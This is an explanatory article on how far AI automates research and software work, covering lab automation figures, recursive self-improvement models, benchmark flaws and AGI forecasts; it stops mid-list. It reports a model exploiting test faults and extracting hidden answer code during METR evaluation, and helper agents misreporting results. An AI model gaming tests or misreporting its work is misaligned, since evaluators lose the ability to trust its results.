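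A proof also has limited use until people understand it. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and had already worked out many of its consequences, so they mainly hoped a proof would give them new ideas. Some results do become certain at once. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime that was guaranteed to work only if the generalized hypothesis was true. That guarantee now holds, but since 2002 a different method has offered one without that assumption, and most software uses quick tests whose chance of error is negligible. Axios suggested that AI's skill at mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. It may, but a proof of the hypothesis does not help a biologist who was already assuming it was true.

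Codes are the most likely exception, since they depend directly on certain mathematical problems being hard. In early December the US National Security Agency told the agencies that run national security systems to strengthen their encryption, citing discoveries by AI companies as well as progress in quantum computing. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Anthropic had just found a method that quantum computers could use even against some of the newer codes. According to a joint government statement, the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Here a theoretical result could matter within months. The slow part is what Wang calls plumbing, because agencies have to find every system that uses an old code, replace it, and isolate the ones they can't replace yet.

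## AI systems as researchers in AI laboratories and in biology

A mathematician who works on a famous conjecture starts with a question that others have already chosen and stated exactly, but most scientists have to choose their own. They then form a hypothesis, design a test, run it, interpret the results and persuade others that they are right. An AI system can be excellent at one of these steps and still leave a scientist with most of the work. A claim that AI "does research" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which steps the system does and who directs it.

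AI companies publish the most detailed figures on the use of AI in research, because they use their own models to develop the next ones. AI research is also an easy field for AI systems to work in, since nearly all its experiments run on computers.

### OpenAI's research intern

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had met the goal it set the previous autumn of having an "automated research intern". This means a system that can do "well-defined" research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Someone must first define those tasks, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

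Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares such stages to an employee's career. A new employee fixes a button that someone has reported as broken, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. OpenAI's intern does the new employee's work and some of the more experienced employee's.

OpenAI sorted the text produced by its coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January 2026, most of the text was code. By August, the agents were doing more in every phase, especially giving technical help and monitoring experiments. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments after attendance fell. High-level planning was still a minimal share of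 the text, but the amount of text is a poor guide to importance, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence.

Agents' success rates, as judged by another AI system, generally rose between January and July. But a researcher had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

The most quoted figure in the announcement is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, the ratio OpenAI's research organisation had reached by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the count. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had far more computing power than in 2025,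 which would have raised the number anyway. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these figures, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic tried to measure the division of work more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from 17 September 2026, introduced an index based on a scale that Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works with no person in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

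| Level | What the AI system does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | More than 90% at this level or above |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then builds, tests and deploys a solution without people | None |

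The share that Claude "leads" had been below 1% in February. The steep rise since then may partly reflect where the boundary between levels is set. If Claude was already doing most of the work on many tasks under close direction, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of them from AL3 to AL4 at once.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Written records are also better evidence of who wrote the code than of who had the idea, which may have come up in an unrecorded conversation.

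The index also does not measure speed. AI had a substantial part in more than nine tenths of the work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in its August risk report Anthropic called its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Those two findings are consistent if the remaining human steps are slow. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster. A 100-day project then takes 64 days, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would take 60 days. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a textbook case at Anthropic, where the people who review code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it.

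Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. When surveyed, Anthropic's staff have given much higher estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, refers to METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR later received extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

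### Whether the loop sustains itself

Faster AI research produces AI systems that are better at doing research, a feedback loop that fields such as marine biology lack. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" depends on that loop, and so does PASTA, Karnofsky's term for AI that can do essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology. People in the field disagree about how much the loop matters in practice. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes some observers who expect full automation and a rapid acceleration, and others who see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

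The economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the loop would have to be. They asked whether AI could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing power. The loop has three links:

1. More capable AI adds to the research effort.
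2. Research effort improves algorithms, so that developers need less computing power for the same result. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years.
3. Better algorithms make the next model more capable.

Each link has a strength, and progress accelerates by itself if the three strengths multiplied together exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated two of the links. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling about every year. In their model, this means that effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress steady, because good ideas get harder to find. For the third link, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so the loop is strong enough only if 4.5 extra points more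 than double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The first link is the hardest to measure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In spring 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Anthropic doesn't believe that its progress has doubled in speed. If the true figure is closer to twofold, the gain is only about 4% per point, although the speed of progress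 and the amount of research effort aren't quite the same thing.

On these numbers, the loop was not sustaining itself. The figures are reassuring only about the period they cover, because they average over more than a year in which the tools improved enormously. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also stress that their model may be wrong and that nobody outside the companies has good data for it.

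Their model also weakens Good's argument, because it shows that full automation would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI researchers improve, progress slows even with no people involved. Progress could also slow because there are too few chips to run experiments on. Some recent algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, so a company that discovered such algorithms faster might still have to wait for the hardware to use them.

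Another possibility is that only narrow capabilities accelerate. AI systems might get rapidly better at tasks a computer can score, including many in AI research, but improve more slowly at other work. For example, The Next Web reports that nine Claude agents worked on an AI training problem with a measurable goal and closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers.

### Agents given an unanswered research question

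Testing AI systems on open-ended research is harder because no program can grade the results. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, and in 2025 one of three such papers scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

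Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, then asked researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result as conference reviewers would. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers. One was about how a language model's "personas", or characteristic ways of behaving, are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the input to a certain kind of model no longer resembles data the model can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to cover running the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access.

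The agents searched the literature, fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People only patched one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents also reported their results honestly. They dropped claims that would have made a better story when the evidence went against them, and caught five cases in which their own helper agents had misreported a result.

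The authors nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But each agent tried its most ambitious idea first, on a small dataset it had picked by hand or made up, and dropped it when the result was poor. It then did the same with the next idea, so it was bound to end up with its weakest one. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

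The agent building a detector tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded from this that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

An AI reviewer read both agents' drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance, often for the same reasons that the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were accurate but dull. Neither agent started over, though each had time to do so and finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to disqualify them.

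People chose the question, which is one of the six steps. Of the other five, the agents were good at running tests and fairly good at forming hypotheses, but poor at designing tests that could settle the question, interpreting failures and persuading readers.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases probably don't explain the rejections, since hand-picked data and a conclusion that doesn't follow are serious faults in any paper. A repeat of the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in much the same way, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. The result may not hold for the more capable models released since.

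This kind of judgement seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions that people and Claude made in AI research. Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. But it is harder to recognise that the last three days of work were wasted than to choose a sensible next step, and the agents in the shadow evaluations struggled mainly with the harder task. The AI reviewers' consistent rejections might be useful for training, because agents could practise against a reliable judge of research. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

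### The enzyme dispute

In biology, people can also disagree about who did which steps. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the Copenhagen account is right, people had already chosen the question and gathered at least some of the evidence. Claude might still have contributed, for example by seeing a connection the group had missed, but that would be helping to interpret results, which is a smaller contribution than discovery. If Claude reached its conclusion without the group's findings, the group would still have been first to study the system, but Claude's work would be much better evidence of what AI can do alone.

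Tristan Buckmaster similarly asked whether OpenAI's model had seen his drafts before it produced its Navier–Stokes proof. Scientists now routinely discuss unpublished work with AI systems, so such disputes will probably become more common. Settling them requires a dated record of what people gave the system and what it produced, because the finished result is not enough, even if it is correct. Usually only the company and the users have that record.

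### Hypotheses tested at the bench

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, shows how prior work can affect even a carefully arranged test. A scientist gives it a research goal in ordinary language. Some copies of Google's Gemini model then propose hypotheses, and others criticise them. A tournament of paired comparisons ranks the surviving hypotheses, and further copies refine or combine them.

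José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave the co-scientist a problem that they had solved but not published. They had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Their experiments indicated that the DNA acquires tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, which lets it enter various hosts. After two days, the co-scientist ranked that explanation first.

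The system had the team's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés told New Scientist that all the parts of the answer had already been published and that the system had put them together. Doing this in two days is useful because scientists often miss connections in a large literature. But the researchers at Imperial had picked the question, produced much of the evidence and done the experiments that showed the answer was right.

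Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, took part in more of the cycle. In May 2025 FutureHouse described how it had used Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The work went as follows:

1. Robin read the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away waste.
2. It suggested existing drugs that might do this, and people tested some of them on cells in the laboratory.
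3. Robin analysed the results and proposed an experiment to find out which genes a promising drug affected. People ran that too, and Robin's analysis pointed to a gene that helps cells get rid of fats.
4. It suggested further drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

Robin formed hypotheses, planned tests, interpreted the results and used them to plan the next round. This is much closer to a scientist's work than predicting a protein's shape, which is all AlphaFold does. The evidence is still only that a drug has a promising effect on cells in a dish, and many drugs with such effects never help a patient.

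eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins meant to attach to 15 chosen targets, and that laboratory tests found working designs for 14 of them. A few years earlier, a general language model would have been an odd choice for this task, because researchers built specialised networks for such work. A laboratory can measure fairly quickly whether a protein attaches to its target, but finding out whether that would help a patient takes much longer.

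### How far this is from PASTA

An AI system would count as PASTA only if people could leave the research process without slowing it down. A laboratory could give the system a budget and a broad aim, such as reducing deaths from heart disease. The system would then choose the questions, get the experiments done, abandon unproductive ones and produce results that others could build on. It would have to do this reliably and in many fields, since one brilliant project would not speed up science as a whole.

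| Case | What people still did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Set priorities, judged results and often stepped in during a task | Responsibility for a whole project |
| Claude at Anthropic | Supervised even the work that Claude led | Any measured work at AL5, and a speed-up to match the amount of automation |
| Agents in the shadow evaluations | Chose the question and set the budget | The judgement to design a decisive test and to start again after a failure |
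| AI co-scientist | Chose the problem and produced the evidence for the answer | Experiments of its own |
| Robin | Chose the disease and did the laboratory work | Proof in patients, and success at more than one problem |
| Claude's protein designs | Set the design task | A reason to think that a given protein would treat a disease |
| The enzyme system | Four years of work, by the Copenhagen group's account | An agreed record of who did what |

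AI research is the closest of these fields to PASTA, and the AI systems working in it mainly lack judgement. A company that solved that problem could, in principle, automate the rest of the work and would need to build only more data centres. That would satisfy only part of Karnofsky's definition, but he expected the feedback loop in AI research to bring the other parts closer.

AI systems in biology lack the same judgement, and their experiments also require physical work. Robots can do some of it, and an AI system could hire people for the rest, much as scientists already send samples to outside companies. Hired technicians would rule out PASTA under a strict reading of the definition, but under a looser one they would matter only if there were too few of them to keep up with the system's ideas. People could test Robin's suggestions as they came, but a thousand copies of Robin would need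 many more technicians, incubators and cells.

The share of tasks that AI leads is a poor measure of progress towards PASTA, because the remaining human steps can limit how fast research moves. A more informative test would be for a laboratory to keep its computing budget and move half its scientists to other work. If its results arrived as quickly as before and were just as good, AI would have taken over more than the easy steps. None of the companies has published such a comparison.

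## Software: from benchmark scores to economic output

Programmers leave records at almost every step between writing code and delivering it to a customer, so researchers can measure AI's effect on those steps. A software repository shows within weeks who changed what, who reviewed it and whether users received it, while a company that designs drugs with AI may wait ten years to find out whether the AI helped patients.

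### SWE-bench Verified

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source projects written in Python. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model receives a report and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and has to change the code without seeing the tests used to grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

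Leading models solved 40% to 52% of the problems in early 2025, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A year later the best score was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in six months. OpenAI therefore checked whether flaws in the problems were causing the remaining failures. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check for three bugs when the description covers only one.

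That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the highest score a model was likely to get by solving problems from their descriptions.

A model that has seen the answers can score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one, it recalled a detail that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the project's later release notes. Gemini 3 Flash could recite a problem's text and its official fix when given only the problem's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* has since estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken too.

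Even a fix that passes sound tests may not be good enough to use. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who had written each one. They also reviewed human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, because they had poor style, broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism. Better instructions and a second attempt might have made many of the rejected fixes acceptable.

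### METR's time horizon

METR tries to avoid saturation by measuring how long a task a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on most of its software tasks, which number more than a hundred, and has the model attempt each task six times. It then fits a curve, which in simplified form is:

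chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success whatever the value of b. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model will succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. For a company that needs the work done correctly 80% of the time, the model's horizon is therefore effectively half an hour.

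METR doesn't use a much stricter standard, such as 99%, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 50% figure partly reflects the mix of tasks. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

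An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an employee's work. METR's experts are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who knows the code. The tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, whereas much office work depends on other people.

For years the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a revised set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

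It is now difficult to check whether it did. Since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies at or beyond the edge of the data, and a handful of results can move it a long way. Cheating makes this worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

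| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

### Pull requests at one company

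Developers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are sets of changes that someone reviews before they are merged into the shared code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

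The study compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone at once, such as the new target. Simply comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive.

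Pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 46%, to AI. Only about 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI tools, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because other statistical methods put the average gain after adoption between 14% and 42%, and developers chose when to adopt the tools.

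The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people didn't meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company coped mainly by giving the work to AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise, but He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

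The researchers regard the result as closer to an upper limit than an average, because the company was keen on AI and had a lot of new code. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Since the company's target counted pull requests, the study doesn't show how much better the product became for customers.

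### From code to downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and submit a pull request. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

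| Stage of the work | Output with all three generations of tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The widely quoted 180% increase in coding activity is in commits. Releases, which are packaged versions for people to use, rose by only 30%. AI agents write wordy code, which inflates the figure for lines of code, but that can't explain the whole gap between lines and releases, because with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion, lines still rose by 228% and releases by 10%.

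Developers may also try a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two non-AI products. Commits jumped when developers adopted them, but the effect soon fell to nothing for one and to 23% for the other, compared with a lasting 109% for interactive AI agents. The figure for releases may be somewhat low because it includes no contribution from autonomous agents, which couldn't publish releases themselves.

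The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than earlier, smaller groups had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall.

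Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have no more attention to give them. Their data include barely a year of apps built with agents and leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. A count of new apps also misses improvements to old ones. If AI helped a bank fix its existing app, millions of people might benefit without downloading a new one.

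### Adoption and profit

Figures for the economy as a whole are rougher. The US Census Bureau's regular survey shows the share of firms using AI rising, though most firms still don't report using it. Adoption is much higher among software developers. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. In McKinsey's 2025 survey on AI, most companies used it somewhere in their business, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit.

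The discouraging profit figure measures how many companies benefited from AI, not how much they gained. Profit can also miss real progress. If every software company can write code more cheaply, competition may force them to cut prices, which passes the benefit to customers. McKinsey's survey also relies on managers' own judgement of what AI did, which METR's research on such surveys suggests is often unreliable.

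### The bottleneck calculation

Even without bad code or slow managers, output would lag behind the amount of code because of Amdahl's law, the limit that applied to code review at Anthropic. As a formula, it is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the steps that were sped up, and s is how many times faster they became. If half of a 100-day project becomes 100 times faster, that part takes 0.5 days and the rest still takes 50. The project then takes 50.5 days, about half the original time.

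| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if it becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

In the first two rows, making the fast steps instant adds little, while extending AI to more steps adds much more. A model that writes code ten times faster than today's may therefore matter less than one that can also test its code.

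The calculation can be too optimistic because it assumes that the steps stay the same and happen one after another, and that the slow ones take as long as before. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size. The calculation also covers only how long one project takes, not how many a team can finish. A team won't finish twice as many projects unless people who used to write code can move to the slow steps, and a programmer can't necessarily do a security reviewer's work.

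It is too pessimistic if AI takes over some of the slow steps. Suppose writing code takes half of a project and reviewing it takes another 40%. Speeding up only the writing doubles the project's overall speed. Speeding up the review as well raises it to nine times the original speed, which is the move from the first row of the table to the second. The company did part of this when it let AI review most pull requests. A business can also reorganise the work, for example by dropping a weekly approval meeting that made sense only when there was little to approve.

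Demirer and colleagues built a more flexible model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean easier substitution. They fitted this elasticity to the autocomplete results and got 0.25. With that value and their other estimates, an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only about 59% if human effort there stayed the same.

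Interactive agents overcame that limit, increasing the number of files changed, the stage after lines of code, by 187%. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents work directly on the later stages as well as supplying them with more code. Releases rose by 20% with these agents, compared with 10% with autocomplete. The bottleneck remains, but it has been moving towards the end of the process as the tools improve.

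### The argument for explosive growth

If AI could eventually do every step, including research, the whole economy might grow much faster. Tom Davidson made the case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, at which the economy doubles in under three years. At its usual rate of about 3%, it takes 23. Growth that fast would easily count as transformative in Karnofsky's sense. The argument goes as follows:

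1. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output. Growth slowly accelerated.
2. In the late nineteenth century, richer families began to have fewer children. Extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate.
3. If AI systems can do the work of employees and researchers, output can produce extra workers again, because a company can build more chips and run more copies.
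4. An office that doubles its computers but not its staff gets less than twice as much done. An economy that doubles its machines and its AI workers could produce about twice as much, and the extra AI researchers would improve its technology as well. Each doubling could then come sooner than the last.

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence was unwarranted.

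In 2025 Erdil and another Epoch researcher, Matthew Barnett, argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work, because research contributes less to growth than people tend to assume. If they are right, automated AI laboratories could produce impressive results for years without much effect on national output.

Bottlenecks are the most serious objection. Economists such as Charles Jones have shown that a similar limit applies to a whole economy when its tasks depend on one another. Davidson's fourth step therefore requires AI, with robots where necessary, to replace people in nearly all important tasks. Replacing them in only most tasks could produce a large one-off gain followed by ordinary growth.

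### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that the speed of AI's economic effects will depend more on how fast it spreads through the economy than on how capable it is. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, adopting them, and changing organisations, skills and laws so that society gets the full benefit. They think the last of these takes decades, however fast the methods improve.

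Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners first used electric motors to replace a central steam engine and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor, laid out their buildings to suit the flow of work and trained people differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, because people need time to find out where it fails.

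People who expect explosive growth can reply that sufficiently capable AI could plan its own introduction, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. New companies run largely by AI wouldn't need to reorganise and could take customers from existing ones that adapted too slowly. That would remove much of the delay inside companies, but new companies would still need licences, premises, customers' trust and experience of what goes wrong. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the delay comes from a shortage of capable workers, which AI could relieve.

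### What the measurements can decide

| Measure | If the explosive-growth argument is right | If the normal-technology argument is right | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Once AI can do the later stages too, releases and use catch up with the amount of code | They lag for years while companies and users adjust | Commits up 180%, releases up 30%, use of new apps flat |
| Companies | Some produce many times more with the same staff | Gains are gradual and uneven | One company doubled its pull requests in ten months; fewer than half of the companies in McKinsey's 2025 survey reported any effect on profit |
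| World output | Growth rises from about 3% a year towards 30% | Growth stays within its historical range for decades | No explosive growth |

The last column fits the normal-technology argument better as a description of the present. Even the company that doubled its pull requests gained little in its older code, much like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old floor plan. But the company reached its target in ten months, while electricity took decades to change factories. That comparison is too favorable to AI, since writing more pull requests is a much smaller change than redesigning a factory.

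Davidson can accept every figure in the table and still expect growth to accelerate later, because his argument is about AI that can replace people in nearly every task, and no company in these studies had such a system. The figures do count against the common assumption that output will double when coding scores or commits double.

If AI could do nearly all jobs more cheaply than people and world economic growth still stayed at 3% for the next 20 years, that would be strong evidence against Davidson's argument. Several years of growth above 10% would be equally strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's. Software should provide some evidence sooner, because AI can already be used in the later stages of software work. If Demirer and colleagues repeated their study with newer agents and found releases and use rising almost as fast as commits, that would suggest AI can do the work that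 had been slowing them down. If releases and use still lagged as far behind commits while the agents kept improving, customers and organisations would probably be causing most of the delay.

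## Forecasting questions that define general AI in different ways

People usually rely on forecasts to date the kind of AI that Davidson's argument requires, but the forecasts disagree by decades. In October 2026, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. That spring, a panel of experts had given 2050. In 2023, AI researchers gave 2047 for one event and 2116 for another that sounds almost the same. Much of the disagreement comes from resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine the answer to a forecasting question, although the forecasts also came from different people at different times.

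### The two Metaculus questions

Anyone can enter forecasts on Metaculus, which combines them into a community prediction. The easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has been open since January 2020. In an early version, under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it requires one system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

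1. Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that last ran in 2019. The medal was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in typed conversation, and nobody ever won it.
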